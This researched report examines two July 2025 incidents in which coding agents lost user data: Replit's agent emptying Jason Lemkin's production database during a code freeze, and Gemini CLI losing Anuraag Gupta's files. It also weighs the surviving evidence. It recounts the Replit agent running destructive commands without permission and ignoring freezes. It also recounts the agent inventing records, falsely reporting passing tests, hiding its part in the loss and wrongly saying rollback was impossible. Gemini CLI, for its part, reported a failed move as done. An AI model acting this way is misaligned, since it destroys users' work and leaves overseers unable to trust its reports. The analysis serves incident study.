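# What the Replit and Gemini CLI coding agents told users after destroying data in July 2025

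## The two agents, their users and the surviving evidence

A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools to write code and run commands with limited human approval. In July 2025, within a week of each other, two coding agents in public use destroyed or lost their users' data and then gave those users false accounts of what had happened. One belonged to Replit, whose platform lets people build apps in a web browser. The other was Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command-line terminal.

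Replit's user was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software trade. He was building an app by telling the agent in plain English what he wanted, which is called vibe coding. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he posted about it daily on X from 13 July, which he counted as Day 4. The app's production database, the live database it ran on, held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. On Day 8, 17 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had been inventing data and misreporting tests. By the end of that day it had also deleted the production database, during a code freeze (an instruction to change nothing for a period) that Lemkin had given in chat. The agent told him that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible, but a rollback worked the next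 day.

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was comparing Gemini CLI with Anthropic's Claude Code. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. Gemini CLI reported that the files had been moved, but Gupta could not find the folder. After attempts to recover the files failed, the agent wrote that it had lost his data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the event to 21 July, and WinBuzzer dates Gupta's published account to 25 July.

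### How a coding agent works

A language model produces only text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, the software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and sets its permissions. The user's request enters the context window, which is the text the model can read when it produces its next output. The model then proposes a command. Depending on the permissions, the harness runs the command, refuses it or requests the user's approval first. The harness adds any output from the command to the context window, and the model either proposes another command or writes a message to the user.

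*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of this arrangement for its Claude models, in which the model returns "a structured call that your application executes". The calls and their results are in the same message history as the conversation. Harnesses differ in detail, but an agent may repeat the loop dozens of times between user messages.

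The model generates its final message the same way it generates all its other text, and nothing in the basic loop compares that message with what the commands printed. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to copy twelve invoices into a folder called "archive". The model proposes a copy command and the harness runs it. The output reads "11 files copied" and "invoice-07.pdf: permission denied". The command also returns an exit code of 1, where zero normally means success. The model then tells the user that all twelve invoices are in the archive. A user who doesn't open the command output has only that statement to rely on.

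Sometimes the harness fails to pass the terminal's full output to the model. In a post on the Cursor forum titled *Intermittent/Incomplete Terminal Output Capture Issue with PowerShell Scripts*, a user of that coding tool reported that the terminal showed a script's complete output, while the tool passed on a truncated version without the final status message. A picture of a user's terminal is therefore decent evidence of what the computer printed, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the model could read.

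### What an agent could have known

The blame a false statement deserves depends partly on where the correct information was when the model wrote it. The possibilities fall into three grades.

*In context* means that the truth was already in the agent's context window. In the missing invoice example, the agent's message contradicted an error line that had entered its context one step earlier.

*Checkable* means that the agent could have found the truth with a tool it had. Suppose the copy command had printed nothing and returned zero, although no file had arrived. The context window would contain no sign of trouble, but the agent could have run one more command to list the archive folder and seen that the files were missing. Programmers call this a read-after-write check, which means reading the file system or database after changing it to confirm that the change happened.

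*Out of reach* means that the agent had no way to find out the truth. For example, if the user asks whether a colleague has a spare copy of invoice 7 on a laptop that is switched off, the agent can't find out by running a command. It can still answer correctly by saying that it doesn't know.

Each grade applies to a single statement, and one message can easily contain statements of all three grades. The grades are also harder to tell apart in practice than in the invoice case. A tool may exist, but the harness may block its use on the relevant folder. In a long session, the harness may also drop or condense old text, removing something the model once read from its context window. Lemkin worked with the agent for more than 100 hours, according to SaaStr's own retrospective. The grades don't measure intent. A false statement about something in the context window is the hardest to excuse, but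 models do misread what is there.

Placing a statement in the first grade requires the text that the model received, and placing it in the second requires knowing which tools and permissions the agent had. The two incidents left very different evidence about both.

### The evidence from Replit

Nearly everything public about the Replit case comes from Lemkin's posts and the images he attached, which TechTarget describes as "what appeared to be screenshots" of his chat with the agent. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* transcribes several of them. In one, the agent writes that it ran `npm run db:push` without permission after Drizzle, a library for managing databases from code, had reported "No changes detected". A script named `db:push` normally alters a database's tables to match the definitions in the project.

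That screenshot is the only public source for the command, and it shows a post-failure account. Such an account is what an agent tells the user after something has gone wrong: what it did, what resulted and what the user can still recover. This one is also a confession, meaning that the agent admits fault and offers a reason, whether or not what it says is true. Lemkin had to prompt the agent for it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* prints one of his questions, which already stated the accusation: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The screenshots are therefore good evidence of what the agent wrote but rather poor evidence of what it did. Lemkin, an angry customer, also selected them from a very long session.

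Neither Lemkin nor Replit appears to have published an execution log, a record of the commands the agent ran with their times and outputs. Replit is more likely than Lemkin to have one, because the agent, harness and database all ran on its platform. *Fast Company* reported that Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and kept the data in Replit's own database, in a passage quoted by the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

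Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on 20 July that the agent "deleted data from the production database", in a post that LatestLY embeds. His admission carries some weight because he had strong commercial reasons to deny the deletion and was in a position to have the logs read. The deletion is therefore about as well established as it can be without the logs. TechTarget also reports his explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". This explanation is less well established because it puts the company in a better light and nobody outside Replit has been able to test it.

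SaaStr's retrospective is useful for its description of the set-up, in which one database served both development and live use and the agent was given eleven warnings in capital letters. It is less reliable on causes. It repeats as fact the agent's own confession that it "panicked" at empty query results and ran destructive commands, with only the quotation marks to signal doubt. The article also refers to "his executive database", which reads as if someone other than Lemkin wrote parts of it.

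Replit's public documentation does not depend on anyone's memory of the incident. The Stack quotes the company's quick-start guide, in which a rollback covers "any database changes" as well as code. This is directly relevant to whether the truth about recovery could be checked.

Accounts also differ on who recovered the data. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while *Fast Company* credits Replit. Both could be true if Lemkin started the recovery and Replit's system completed it, but no published record settles the question.

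### The evidence from Gemini CLI

Gupta left better evidence. As anuraag2601 on the discussion site Hacker News, he posted *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which links to a detailed write-up. He also filed issue 4586 in google-gemini/gemini-cli on GitHub, where Google develops the tool in public. The AI Incident Database links to a text file attached to that issue, and the database's editor calls the file a "purported record" of the full conversation in PowerShell, a Windows command line. Because Gemini CLI runs in a terminal on the user's own machine, Gupta could save the session without asking Google for it.

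A transcript like this shows the user's requests, the agent's commands and the agent's messages in order, so a reader can check a claim against what came before it. However, only Gupta can vouch that it is authentic, and a text file is easy to edit, though there is no sign that he edited this one. The Cursor report is another reason for caution, because a record of the terminal may not match what the harness gave the model.

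Unlike his transcript, Gupta's diagnosis is an inference, which he made afterwards from the session and from how Windows behaves. According to WinBuzzer's summary, the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and each file that it "moved" overwrote the one before. This may well be right, but the press reported it as a finding.

The Gemini case has nothing like Masad's admission. Slashdot, quoting the news site Mashable, reports that Google had not answered a request for comment by publication.

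### How later records changed the story

Most people who look up these incidents will find them in a catalogue, or in a paper that cites one. News reports had begun to change the wording before the catalogues adopted it. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that Replit's agent had wiped a "codebase", but referred to a database in the article. CPO Magazine reported in *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project* that the work had been "irrevocably" deleted, although Lemkin had announced the successful rollback on 18 July.

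Two catalogues matter most. The AI Incident Database groups press reports under short summaries by its editors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* covers Replit with five press reports and no log, and it uses "reportedly" throughout. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects and classifies news automatically. The text of the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) carries the label "AI generated". Details of the deletion changed from one record to the next:

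| Record | Made from | Date | Command | What became of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's posts and screenshots | His chat with the agent | 17 July | `npm run db:push`, by the agent's account | Restored by rollback |
| AI Incident Database | Five press reports | 18 July | "Destructive commands" | "Significant data loss", with recovery delayed |
| OECD | News articles | 19 July | None | "Permanent data loss" |
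| Solozobov | The OECD entry | Placeholder times | `DROP DATABASE` | Deletion, with no step for the recovery |

The earliest date, 17 July, has the best support because Lemkin's Day 9 post of 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces, dates the deletion to "yesterday".

The OECD entry's summary is a more serious problem than its date. It says the agent deleted the database and "fabricated data to cover up the error", but Lemkin's complaints about invented data came before the deletion and concerned bugs in the app. Combining these separate complaints makes the agent seem more cunning than the evidence supports. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* similarly combines Gupta's lost files with an unrelated security flaw that could have let an attacker extract data. It then reports that Google issued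 urgent patches, so a reader would naturally conclude that they were a response to Gupta's complaint.

Solozobov's paper measures how much of an agent's decision an investigator could recover from various kinds of logs, and includes Replit as a comparison case. The case has four fragments: a user's prompt, a stretch of model reasoning marked as opaque, a tool call carrying a `DROP DATABASE` command, and the resulting deletion. Solozobov states that these fragments are a reconstruction tied to the OECD entry and "not a primary trace export". The paper rates the agent's action in the Replit case as fully recoverable, but that rating relies on the `DROP DATABASE` command, which has no visible source. The OECD entry contains no command, and Lemkin's screenshots show a different one.

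How we judge the agent depends partly on which command it ran. `DROP DATABASE` only serves to remove an entire database, so the consequence would have been obvious to an agent that issued it during a freeze. An agent that ran `db:push` after the words "No changes detected" may have expected nothing to happen. Neither version comes from a log, and the actual command could have been a different one, but the `db:push` version does come from the session itself.

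Additional catalogue entries for the Replit deletion add little evidence, because their sources lead back to Lemkin and Masad. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list the deletion as AIR-2025-0061, one of 487 events. They require a working source link and a verbatim quotation for every record, and they merged 115 duplicate candidates so that a much-reported event counts once. They warn that these rules establish "source linkage and quote support, not independent reproduction".

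*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter standard, for insurance claims. It separates event reconstruction, which establishes what happened, from state reconstruction, which establishes what the AI system consisted of at the time: its instructions, context, model, settings, tools and permissions. Under this standard, evidence is good enough for a claim when an outsider can determine five things without relying on the insured party's memory or narrative: what state the system was in, what inputs shaped its behaviour, which controls applied, what it output or did, and how that caused the loss.

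The public material on Replit covers the controls fairly well, since SaaStr and Masad agree that the agent could reach live data. It includes almost nothing about the system's state beyond a line from an instruction file called replit.md. Only fragments of the inputs survive, and the only surviving record of the action is the agent's own account. Gupta's transcript, if genuine, records inputs and actions much more fully, though it can't show the model's settings or prove what the harness passed on. Leung and colleagues expect gaps of this kind wherever a vendor holds the records. They propose a contract, signed before any incident, that requires the vendor to keep the logs and hand them over.

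## Replit: invented records and false test reports

Lemkin's complaints about false information began on 13 July, several days before the deletion. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) summarises Lemkin's posts on X day by day from 10 July, when the project began. By 12 July he was spending about 80% of his time clicking through the app to find bugs. He doesn't write code, so he described the bugs to the agent and relied on it to fix them. He could judge the app only by what the agent told him and by what appeared on the screen, which the agent had also produced.

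On the 13th the app stopped working, and Lemkin kept running into the same faults. Rebholz reports that the agent added fake people to the database that day to help it resolve issues, and that it overwrote the database "without asking". Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, reports that by that day the agent had also generated fake reports and built a parallel algorithm that made the app appear to work.

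### The substitute algorithm and the invented people

None of the press accounts explains what the algorithm calculated, but the general technique is familiar to programmers. Suppose an app should rank executives by how well they suit a company, and the ranking code crashes on incomplete records. An agent could repair the code, or it could leave it broken, write a second function that returns a plausible ranking without reading the records, and connect the screen to that function. The user sees a ranked list either way. Such placeholders are called stubs, and they do no harm while everyone knows about them. The agent misleads the user when it says the ranking works or lets the screen give that impression.

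Developers often fill a database with made-up records to test an app, but normally in a development copy. Lemkin had no such copy, so any test records the agent created would have gone into the live app. This may well be how the first fake people got there. It wouldn't explain why Lemkin had to notice them himself. According to Rebholz, he complained on 14 July that the agent was making up data again.

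The accounts quote no message in which the agent called these people real, so the charge that it passed them off as real rests on Lemkin's description. The "fake reports" are even less clear, because Lemkin might have meant either the agent's progress reports to him or reports that the app was supposed to generate from its data. Only false progress reports would be false statements by the agent about its own work.

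Lemkin was probably not the only user to see such behaviour. In a Verlicity AI podcast episode, the entrepreneurs Cristian Worthington and Sandra Giffin describe a coding agent that faked results, hardcoded data (typed values directly into the program) and added fallbacks that only appeared to work. They also tell Lemkin's story in the episode, so his account may have influenced how they describe their own experience.

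### When the agent invented the 4,000 people

After the deletion itself, the best-known detail of the Replit case is the agent's database of 4,000 fictional people. Many retellings describe it as a cover-up of the deletion. According to Audience Intelligence, the agent replaced the records it had destroyed with 4,000 invented profiles. Leo's Lightbulbs says it created the accounts to hide the damage. SFist gives no number but also says the agent fabricated user data to cover up the incident.

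Lemkin described the invented people before he found his database empty. In a podcast interview quoted by it-daily, he said that "No one in this database of 4,000 people existed". The article doesn't name the episode, but it attributes two other complaints to him, that the agent had "lied on purpose" and that it had overwritten code over the weekend. Both appear in SaaStr's write-up of *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC. 20VC put the video on YouTube at 13:59 UTC on 17 July, about seven in the morning in California. By Rebholz's account, Lemkin found his database empty in the early hours of the next day, after working late.

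The recording must be older than the upload, because in it Lemkin says he had spent $600 on credits in six days, and the sixth day of his project was 15 July. The invented people therefore existed before the deletion, probably by about two days, and may be the same fake people that Rebholz and Gil date to 13 July. No source links the number 4,000 to that date.

One line in SaaStr's write-up seems to contradict this. It lists "deleted his entire database" among the lessons of the episode, as if the agent had already done so when Lemkin spoke. But the write-up is undated and the line is a summary, not a quotation, so the writer may have added the mention of the deletion later. The line could also refer to the overwriting of 13 July.

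Lemkin found the database empty, which also contradicts the claim that the agent filled it with records of 4,000 made-up people to hide the loss.

The mistaken idea that the agent invented users to hide the deletion is understandable. Lemkin did accuse the agent of hiding what it had done, writing on 18 July, "Possibly worse, it hid and lied about it". The headline of Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) then listed the wiped database, the invented users and the lies to cover the agent's tracks in that order, which a reader could take for the order of events. According to Gil, the agent had also begun overwriting the actual database with fake entries by day four. If so, fake records did replace some real data, but this began days before the deletion.

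Lemkin said the agent invented data to hide a different problem, which was that its software didn't work. In a 17 July post quoted by TechTarget, he wrote that it "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". In a later episode of the podcast, according to SaaStr, he offered a rough rule for when Anthropic's Claude does this. It tries the first time it is asked to do something, begins to cheat the second time, and makes things up the third. The Stack reports that his agent ran on two Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The rule is his impression after ten days and isn't based on any counts, but it fits 13 July, when the fake people appeared while the same faults kept coming back.

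It is unclear what happened to the records of the 4,000 invented people. At the time of the deletion, the database held records on 1,206 executives, which the agent later called Lemkin's "authentic" professional network. The invented records may already have been gone, or they may always have been in a separate table.

### What Lemkin forbade eleven times

Cybernews also quotes a LinkedIn video in which Lemkin said of the agent, "I told it 11 times in ALL CAPS DON'T DO IT". Just before this, he said that he "never asked to do this" and that the agent "did it on its own". The quotation doesn't show what "this" was, and outlets have interpreted it differently. Cybernews took it to mean changing the code. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) says the same, but it follows Cybernews so closely, even repeating the same Reddit joke, that it is hardly independent evidence. Leo's Lightbulbs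 gives the eleven orders as "don't touch prod", meaning the production system, and Audience Intelligence connects them to the code freeze.

"This" almost certainly did not refer to the deletion. In the video, Lemkin says that he has spent 80 hours vibe coding, that the agent lied all weekend and that it admitted lying on purpose. He says the same things in nearly the same words on the podcast that appeared on the morning of 17 July. By the time the deletion made the news, he had spent more than 100 hours on the project. The video is probably a clip from the podcast recording or a remark from the same few days. In either case, the eleven orders came before the deletion, and probably before the freeze as well.

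The remaining possibilities are that Lemkin's eleven orders were about overwriting code or about inventing people. Cybernews' reading, that they were about code, has somewhat better support. On the podcast, Lemkin complains of watching Replit "overwrite my code on its own without asking me all weekend long", and the phrase "on its own" also appears in the video. But he also talked about the 4,000 invented people in that period, so he may have meant them, or both. The eleven orders don't prove that the agent defied eleven warnings before it deleted the database. The freeze was a separate instruction, and the case that the agent broke it doesn't depend on the eleven orders.

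Repeating an order in capitals may make the model less likely to propose a forbidden command, but it doesn't change the agent's permissions.

### How a "tests passed" message can be false

Lemkin considered the test reports worse than the fake data. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of an app on a known input and compares the result with the correct answer. For example, a test for a function that counts a company's executives might create a company with three executives, run the function and check that the answer is 3. A program called a test runner runs all the tests, prints a line such as "41 passed, 1 failed" and returns an exit code.

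For a user who can't read code, "tests passed" is close to the only technical assurance on offer. It can mislead in several ways, which leave different traces:

| What happened | In the example | What the context window would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never ran the test | The agent writes "all tests pass" without starting the runner | No test command and no result |
| The test ran and failed | The function returned 0 and the runner printed "1 failed" | The failure line and a non-zero exit code |
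| The test checked only invented data | The function can count three made-up executives but crashes on the real records | A genuine pass, and the made-up records |
| The agent rewrote the test to pass | The function returned 0, so the agent changed the expected answer from 3 to 0 | A genuine pass, and the agent's own edit |

Test reports based on invented data are harder to judge, because unit tests are supposed to use small made-up inputs. If an agent says the code passed a test on three made-up executives, and it did, the report is true but covers only that test. It becomes false if the user asked for a check on the real records, or if the agent offers the pass as proof that the whole app works.

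This is also the case with some specific evidence. Rebholz reports that on 16 July the agent admitted to making up test results, using hardcoded data instead of the actual data the test needed. The agent may have hardcoded the test's inputs, in which case a test did run, or its results, in which case nothing was tested. The source is the agent's own admission, which could also be wrong.

The other two complaints contain less detail. On 17 July Lemkin wrote that the worst of the agent's falsehoods that day was "lying about our unit test". *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes his thread about the deletion, in which he wrote, "It lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed", and added that he had caught it when a batch job failed. The word "again" suggests a second occasion, though both posts could refer to the same one. It-daily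 restated these complaints as a claim that the agent had run "manipulated" unit tests, which would mean it had rewritten them. Lemkin may have believed that, but his quoted words are consistent with every row of the table.

The failed batch job shows that part of the app was broken, but a broken app can still pass its unit tests, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the tests passed. The test in the example supplies its own records for three executives, so it would pass even if the live database had no records. If the agent ran tests like this after the deletion, "the tests passed" would have been true but misleading.

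To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need the commands the agent ran before each message and its edits to the test files. The Stack points out that Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events. Restoring his data may also have erased some of the evidence, because the Replit guide that The Stack quotes lists "AI conversation context" among the things a rollback discards. Replit may have kept its own copy of the conversation.

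### What the agent could have known about its own work

Whichever row of the table applies, the agent would normally have had enough information in its context to report correctly, without using another tool or knowing anything about Replit's platform. If it never started the test runner, its history contained no test run. If it ran a test that failed, its history contained the failure line. If it invented the data or changed the expected answer, it had written that text itself.

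The text could still have gone missing if the harness truncated the runner's output or condensed that part of the session. Or, if the harness gave Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 separate context windows, one model could have run the tests and the other could have written to Lemkin from a bad summary. Replit has not published how it divided the work between them. These explanations are plausible for a single false report, but less convincing for complaints on 16, 17 and 18 July, when Lemkin was challenging the agent about this subject.

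The invented people are a slightly different case, because the agent may have lost the information that they were fake. That information was in its context when it created them. Days later the harness might have dropped that part of the session, and a database query would have returned 4,000 ordinary-looking names with nothing to mark them as fake. The agent could then have described them as real, and nothing in its context window would have contradicted it. Lemkin came close to this idea when he said that Claude "speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up". Even so, the agent could probably have checked by searching the project for the code that generated the names, if that code was still there.

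The agent could check the substitute algorithm more easily than the invented people, because the algorithm was in the app's code, which the agent could read at any time. Saying the feature worked was therefore at best careless.

Masad's explanation about missing internal documents can't excuse the invented records and false test reports. Without those documents, an agent might misdescribe what Replit's platform can do, including whether it can restore a database, but the agent doesn't need them to report whether it ran a test.

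## Replit: the deleted database and the claim that rollback was impossible

Lemkin made fairly good progress on his project on 17 July, the day he accused the agent of lying about its tests. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his Day 9 thread, in which he recalled having "much better" core pages by the end of that day. He also complained that the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes", so the freeze it broke that day was not the first.

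A code freeze on Replit was only a text instruction to the agent. Lemkin gave his in chat, and the agent later also quoted a written directive, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The project's instruction file, replit.md, was the natural place for such a rule. Replit had introduced these files less than two weeks earlier, and its changelog entry *July 4, 2025* (2025) presents them as a place for coding style and project preferences. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* concludes that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible. When Lemkin tried again after the deletion, the agent broke the new freeze seconds after he had posted that there was no way to enforce one, according to The Register's article, which the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025) reproduces.

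### From the failed batch job to the rollback

Lemkin returned to the project in the early hours of 18 July, and a batch job failed. A batch job processes many records in one run, for example to score every executive, so it has nothing to process if the table is empty.

Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes a message in which the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in, but that the database now appeared empty. Lemkin posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it since his last session. He pressed the agent to explain the failed job, and when he asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, it said yes, named the command it had run and listed the losses.

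The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He passed this on to his followers as fact, writing "No ability to rollback" in a post that Analytics India Magazine quotes. Later on 18 July he posted that the rollback had worked. The Register dates that post to 19 July, probably because of time zones. The Register also dates his Day 7 post to 17 July, while Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* dates it to 16 July.

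The figures of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies come from the agent's list of the damage. The database was empty by then, so the agent must have taken the numbers from something earlier in its context window or guessed them. The first figure is too specific to look like a guess, but the agent wrote the second as "1,196+", which suggests less certainty. SaaStr later repeated both figures, including the plus sign. Neither Lemkin nor Replit seems to have published a count of the restored records.

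The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", which looks like an exaggeration, since the project was eight days old. SaaStr may have spent months collecting the contacts, but the agent had little way of knowing that.

### What the command does

The agent said it ran `npm run db:push`. This command uses npm, a standard tool for JavaScript projects, to run the script named `db:push` in the project's settings. In a project that uses the Drizzle database library, that script would normally run `drizzle-kit push`. Nobody has published the settings from Lemkin's project, so it is unclear whether his script added any options.

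Drizzle works from a code file called the schema, which lists the tables and columns the database should have. After editing the schema, a developer can generate a migration, a file of database commands that people can read before anyone runs it. The developer can instead use a push, in which Drizzle compares the schema with the actual database, works out which commands would make the database match the schema, and runs them. A push applies the changes directly, as Mintlify explains in its reference page, and leaves no migration file to review.

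A push that only adds things is fairly safe, but one that removes things can destroy data, because Drizzle treats the schema as correct and anything missing from it as surplus. Suppose the database has a table called `executives` with 1,206 rows, and an agent rewriting the app's pages changes the name to `people` in the schema. Drizzle then finds `executives` only in the database and `people` only in the schema. Unless someone specifies that the table was renamed, Drizzle may drop `executives` with all its rows and create an empty `people` table, which matches the structure the app's code expects.

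This can happen to tables the developer never thought about. In Answer Overflow's *Issue with Drizzle ORM and drizzle-kit push with Tembo Cloud PostgreSQL*, a user tried to push an ordinary change and got a warning that Drizzle was about to drop two other tables. A database extension had created them, so they presumably weren't in the user's schema.

That user at least got a warning. Drizzle documents a `force` option that accepts all data-loss statements automatically, and Mintlify cautions that it may empty tables or delete data. Drizzle also documents a dry run, which prints the planned changes without applying them. Mintlify doesn't list the dry run, so it may have been added after the incident.

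How we judge the agent depends partly on whether the script used `force`. If it ran without `force` and was about to drop a table, a warning naming the table should have appeared in the agent's context window, and the agent would have had to confirm the change. With `force`, the agent could have destroyed the data without confirming anything.

An unofficial copy of the agent's standing instructions, *Replit_Agent.md*, suggests why it would have used this command. The instructions forbid the agent to alter database tables or use destructive statements such as DELETE unless the user explicitly asks, but they also require it to carry out all migrations through a library such as Drizzle. An agent trying to repair a database would therefore have good reason to use `db:push`. Replit hasn't confirmed that the copy is genuine and may have changed the instructions by mid-July.

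### Whether that command emptied the database

The agent's account of the deletion is hard to reconcile with how Drizzle works. According to Futurism, the agent wrote that it saw empty query results, "panicked" and then destroyed the data. If those results were accurate, the records were already gone when it ran the push. A query on a missing table produces an error, so an empty result normally means that the table exists but contains no matching rows.

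The message "No changes detected" also suggests this. Drizzle prints it when a push finds that the schema and the database already match, so there is nothing to run. Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent had assumed the push would be safe, and that particular push may well have been.

An earlier push may have emptied the database. In the `people` example, the first push leaves an empty table, the app's queries then return nothing, and a second push reports no changes. If that happened here, all the details in the confession would be accurate, but the agent would have blamed the wrong push.

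A test run may also have deleted the data. Test programs often clear the tables they use so that each test starts from a known state. This is harmless in a development copy, but in Lemkin's single shared database it would have wiped the live records. He and the agent had argued about a unit test on 17 July, and The Register reports that he later found Replit couldn't guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. No source says that a test caused the loss, so this is speculation, but it fits the reported details at least as well as the agent's confession.

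The queries may instead have come back empty for a trivial reason, such as a search in the wrong table, and the push may then have destroyed records that were still there. This is closest to what the agent wrote, but it doesn't explain "No changes detected" unless that message came from an earlier push and the agent edited the schema before pushing again.

The agent would still be responsible if an earlier push or a test run had deleted the data, since it would have run those too. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data but didn't name a command. Athrappully reports that he also promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit evidently didn't have the full story on 20 July. Replit doesn't appear to have published the results. There is good evidence that the agent deleted the data, but not for the usual explanation that `db:push` caused the deletion.

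### Whether the agent hid the deletion

The agent told Lemkin fairly early that the database appeared to be empty, but it left out its own part in the loss. It admitted responsibility only after Lemkin had, in his words, "pushed Replit to explain why". Lemkin wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it", but the evidence supports a narrower complaint, because the agent hid the loss itself only briefly, if at all.

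How bad the omission was depends on what was in the agent's context window. If the agent had run the destructive command a few minutes earlier in the same session, the command and its output were still in context, and a message that mentioned only an empty database was seriously misleading. If it had run the command the evening before, the harness might have condensed that part of the session, and the empty database might have been unexplained from the agent's perspective. There seems to have been a gap, since Lemkin wrote of something happening "between my last session and now". *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a *Fast Company* passage that also describes him returning to the project to find the records erased.

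Even in the second case, the agent could have investigated. It had just been told about a failed job, and a careful agent would have said "I may have caused this" and tried to find out. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent named a command, so either it had access to the evidence all along or it guessed.

Lemkin asked the agent to write an apology letter and then complained that it "hid the worst facts". Athrappully mentions this complaint in an article about the deletion, but the letter must have been about the agent's earlier conduct, such as the invented data and the test reports. Tom's Hardware places the letter on Day 8 and notes that Lemkin was still fairly positive about the agent at the end of that day. He didn't yet know that the database was gone, so his complaint doesn't support the charge that the agent hid the deletion.

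### The three parts of the rollback claim

According to Lemkin's post, the agent said that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that the agent had destroyed all versions of the database. He was paraphrasing, so the agent's exact words may have been less definite.

The statements don't fit together well. If Replit's rollback had never covered databases, it had saved no versions for the agent to destroy. The agent might have meant separate development and production copies, but Lemkin had only one database. He could have noticed the conflict without looking anything up, though that is a lot to ask of someone who has just lost his data.

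The agent's claim that rollback did not cover databases would have been roughly correct at the start of May but was wrong by July. On 16 May, Replit (2025) announced "time travel", a feature for moving through a project's history and recovering from missteps. The announcement didn't mention data, but five days later Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, published a fuller description. In that post, *Replit App History*, Soto (2025) explained that Replit had previously let users roll back their code, and that each entry in the history now captured the database as well. By July, the quick-start guide quoted by The Stack also listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts.

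Soto's description also shows why the agent almost certainly hadn't destroyed all versions of the database. Neon keeps a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days, rather than a full copy of the data for every checkpoint. It can rebuild the database as it stood at any moment in that period by creating a branch, which is a second version of the database that shares its unchanged data with the first.

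Suppose an agent drops the `executives` table at 21:40. Neon records the drop as a new change and keeps the history from before 21:40. If the user picks a checkpoint from 21:15, Replit creates a Neon branch from that time, which has all 1,206 rows. The user can preview the app with the old data without changing the current database. If the user then rolls back, Replit replaces the current database with the branch and restores the matching code.

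A command such as `db:push` can drop every table in the current database, but it can't delete the history that Neon stores outside that database. To destroy all versions of the database, the agent would have needed control of Replit's Neon account or of the history itself, and no source suggests that it had either.

The successful rollback disproved the claim that recovery was impossible, though the claim can be read charitably. According to the quick-start guide, a rollback affects "your entire development environment", and an agent with this information might have inferred that a production database was outside its scope. That inference would be sensible for most professional software, but it was wrong here because development and production shared the same database.

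Replit's current documentation makes the agent's claim that rollback was impossible look more reasonable than it was. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and the user has to restore a production database through a separate procedure. These rules suit a platform that keeps development and production databases separate, which Replit did not do in Lemkin's project.

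It isn't clear what made Lemkin try the rollback. Masad wrote that he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, 18 July, the day the rollback succeeded. He may have told Lemkin that recovery was possible, or Lemkin may have opened the project's history and tried the rollback on his own.

### What the agent could have known about recovery

Replit's changelog partly supports Masad's 20 July explanation that the agent lacked the proper internal documents. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), published two weeks after the deletion, announces direct access to the full Replit documentation as a new feature of the agent. This is the company's own record, but it is an ordinary release note that doesn't mention Lemkin, and it would be odd to announce this access as new if the agent had always had it.

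The explanation is weaker than it seems, however, because the sentence about database changes was in a public guide, so the agent didn't need an internal document to find it. By 4 July, Replit had also given the agent web search, which it promoted as a way to fetch up-to-date documentation. One query might have been enough to find the sentence if web search was available in Lemkin's session, but nobody has reported whether it was. Masad described a fix to "force" a search of Replit's documentation, wording that is consistent with an agent that could have searched and didn't.

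No published source shows that the agent had a tool for listing checkpoints. *Replit_Agent.md* describes a command-line shell, a tool for database queries and a tool that checks whether a database is available, but none of these would list checkpoints directly. Soto mentions that every checkpoint had a matching commit in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. The agent could probably have used the shell to run `git log`, which prints a project's commits with their dates, and seen that Replit had been saving the project regularly. The commits wouldn't have shown whether the saved states included data, but they would have been a good reason not to say that everything was gone.

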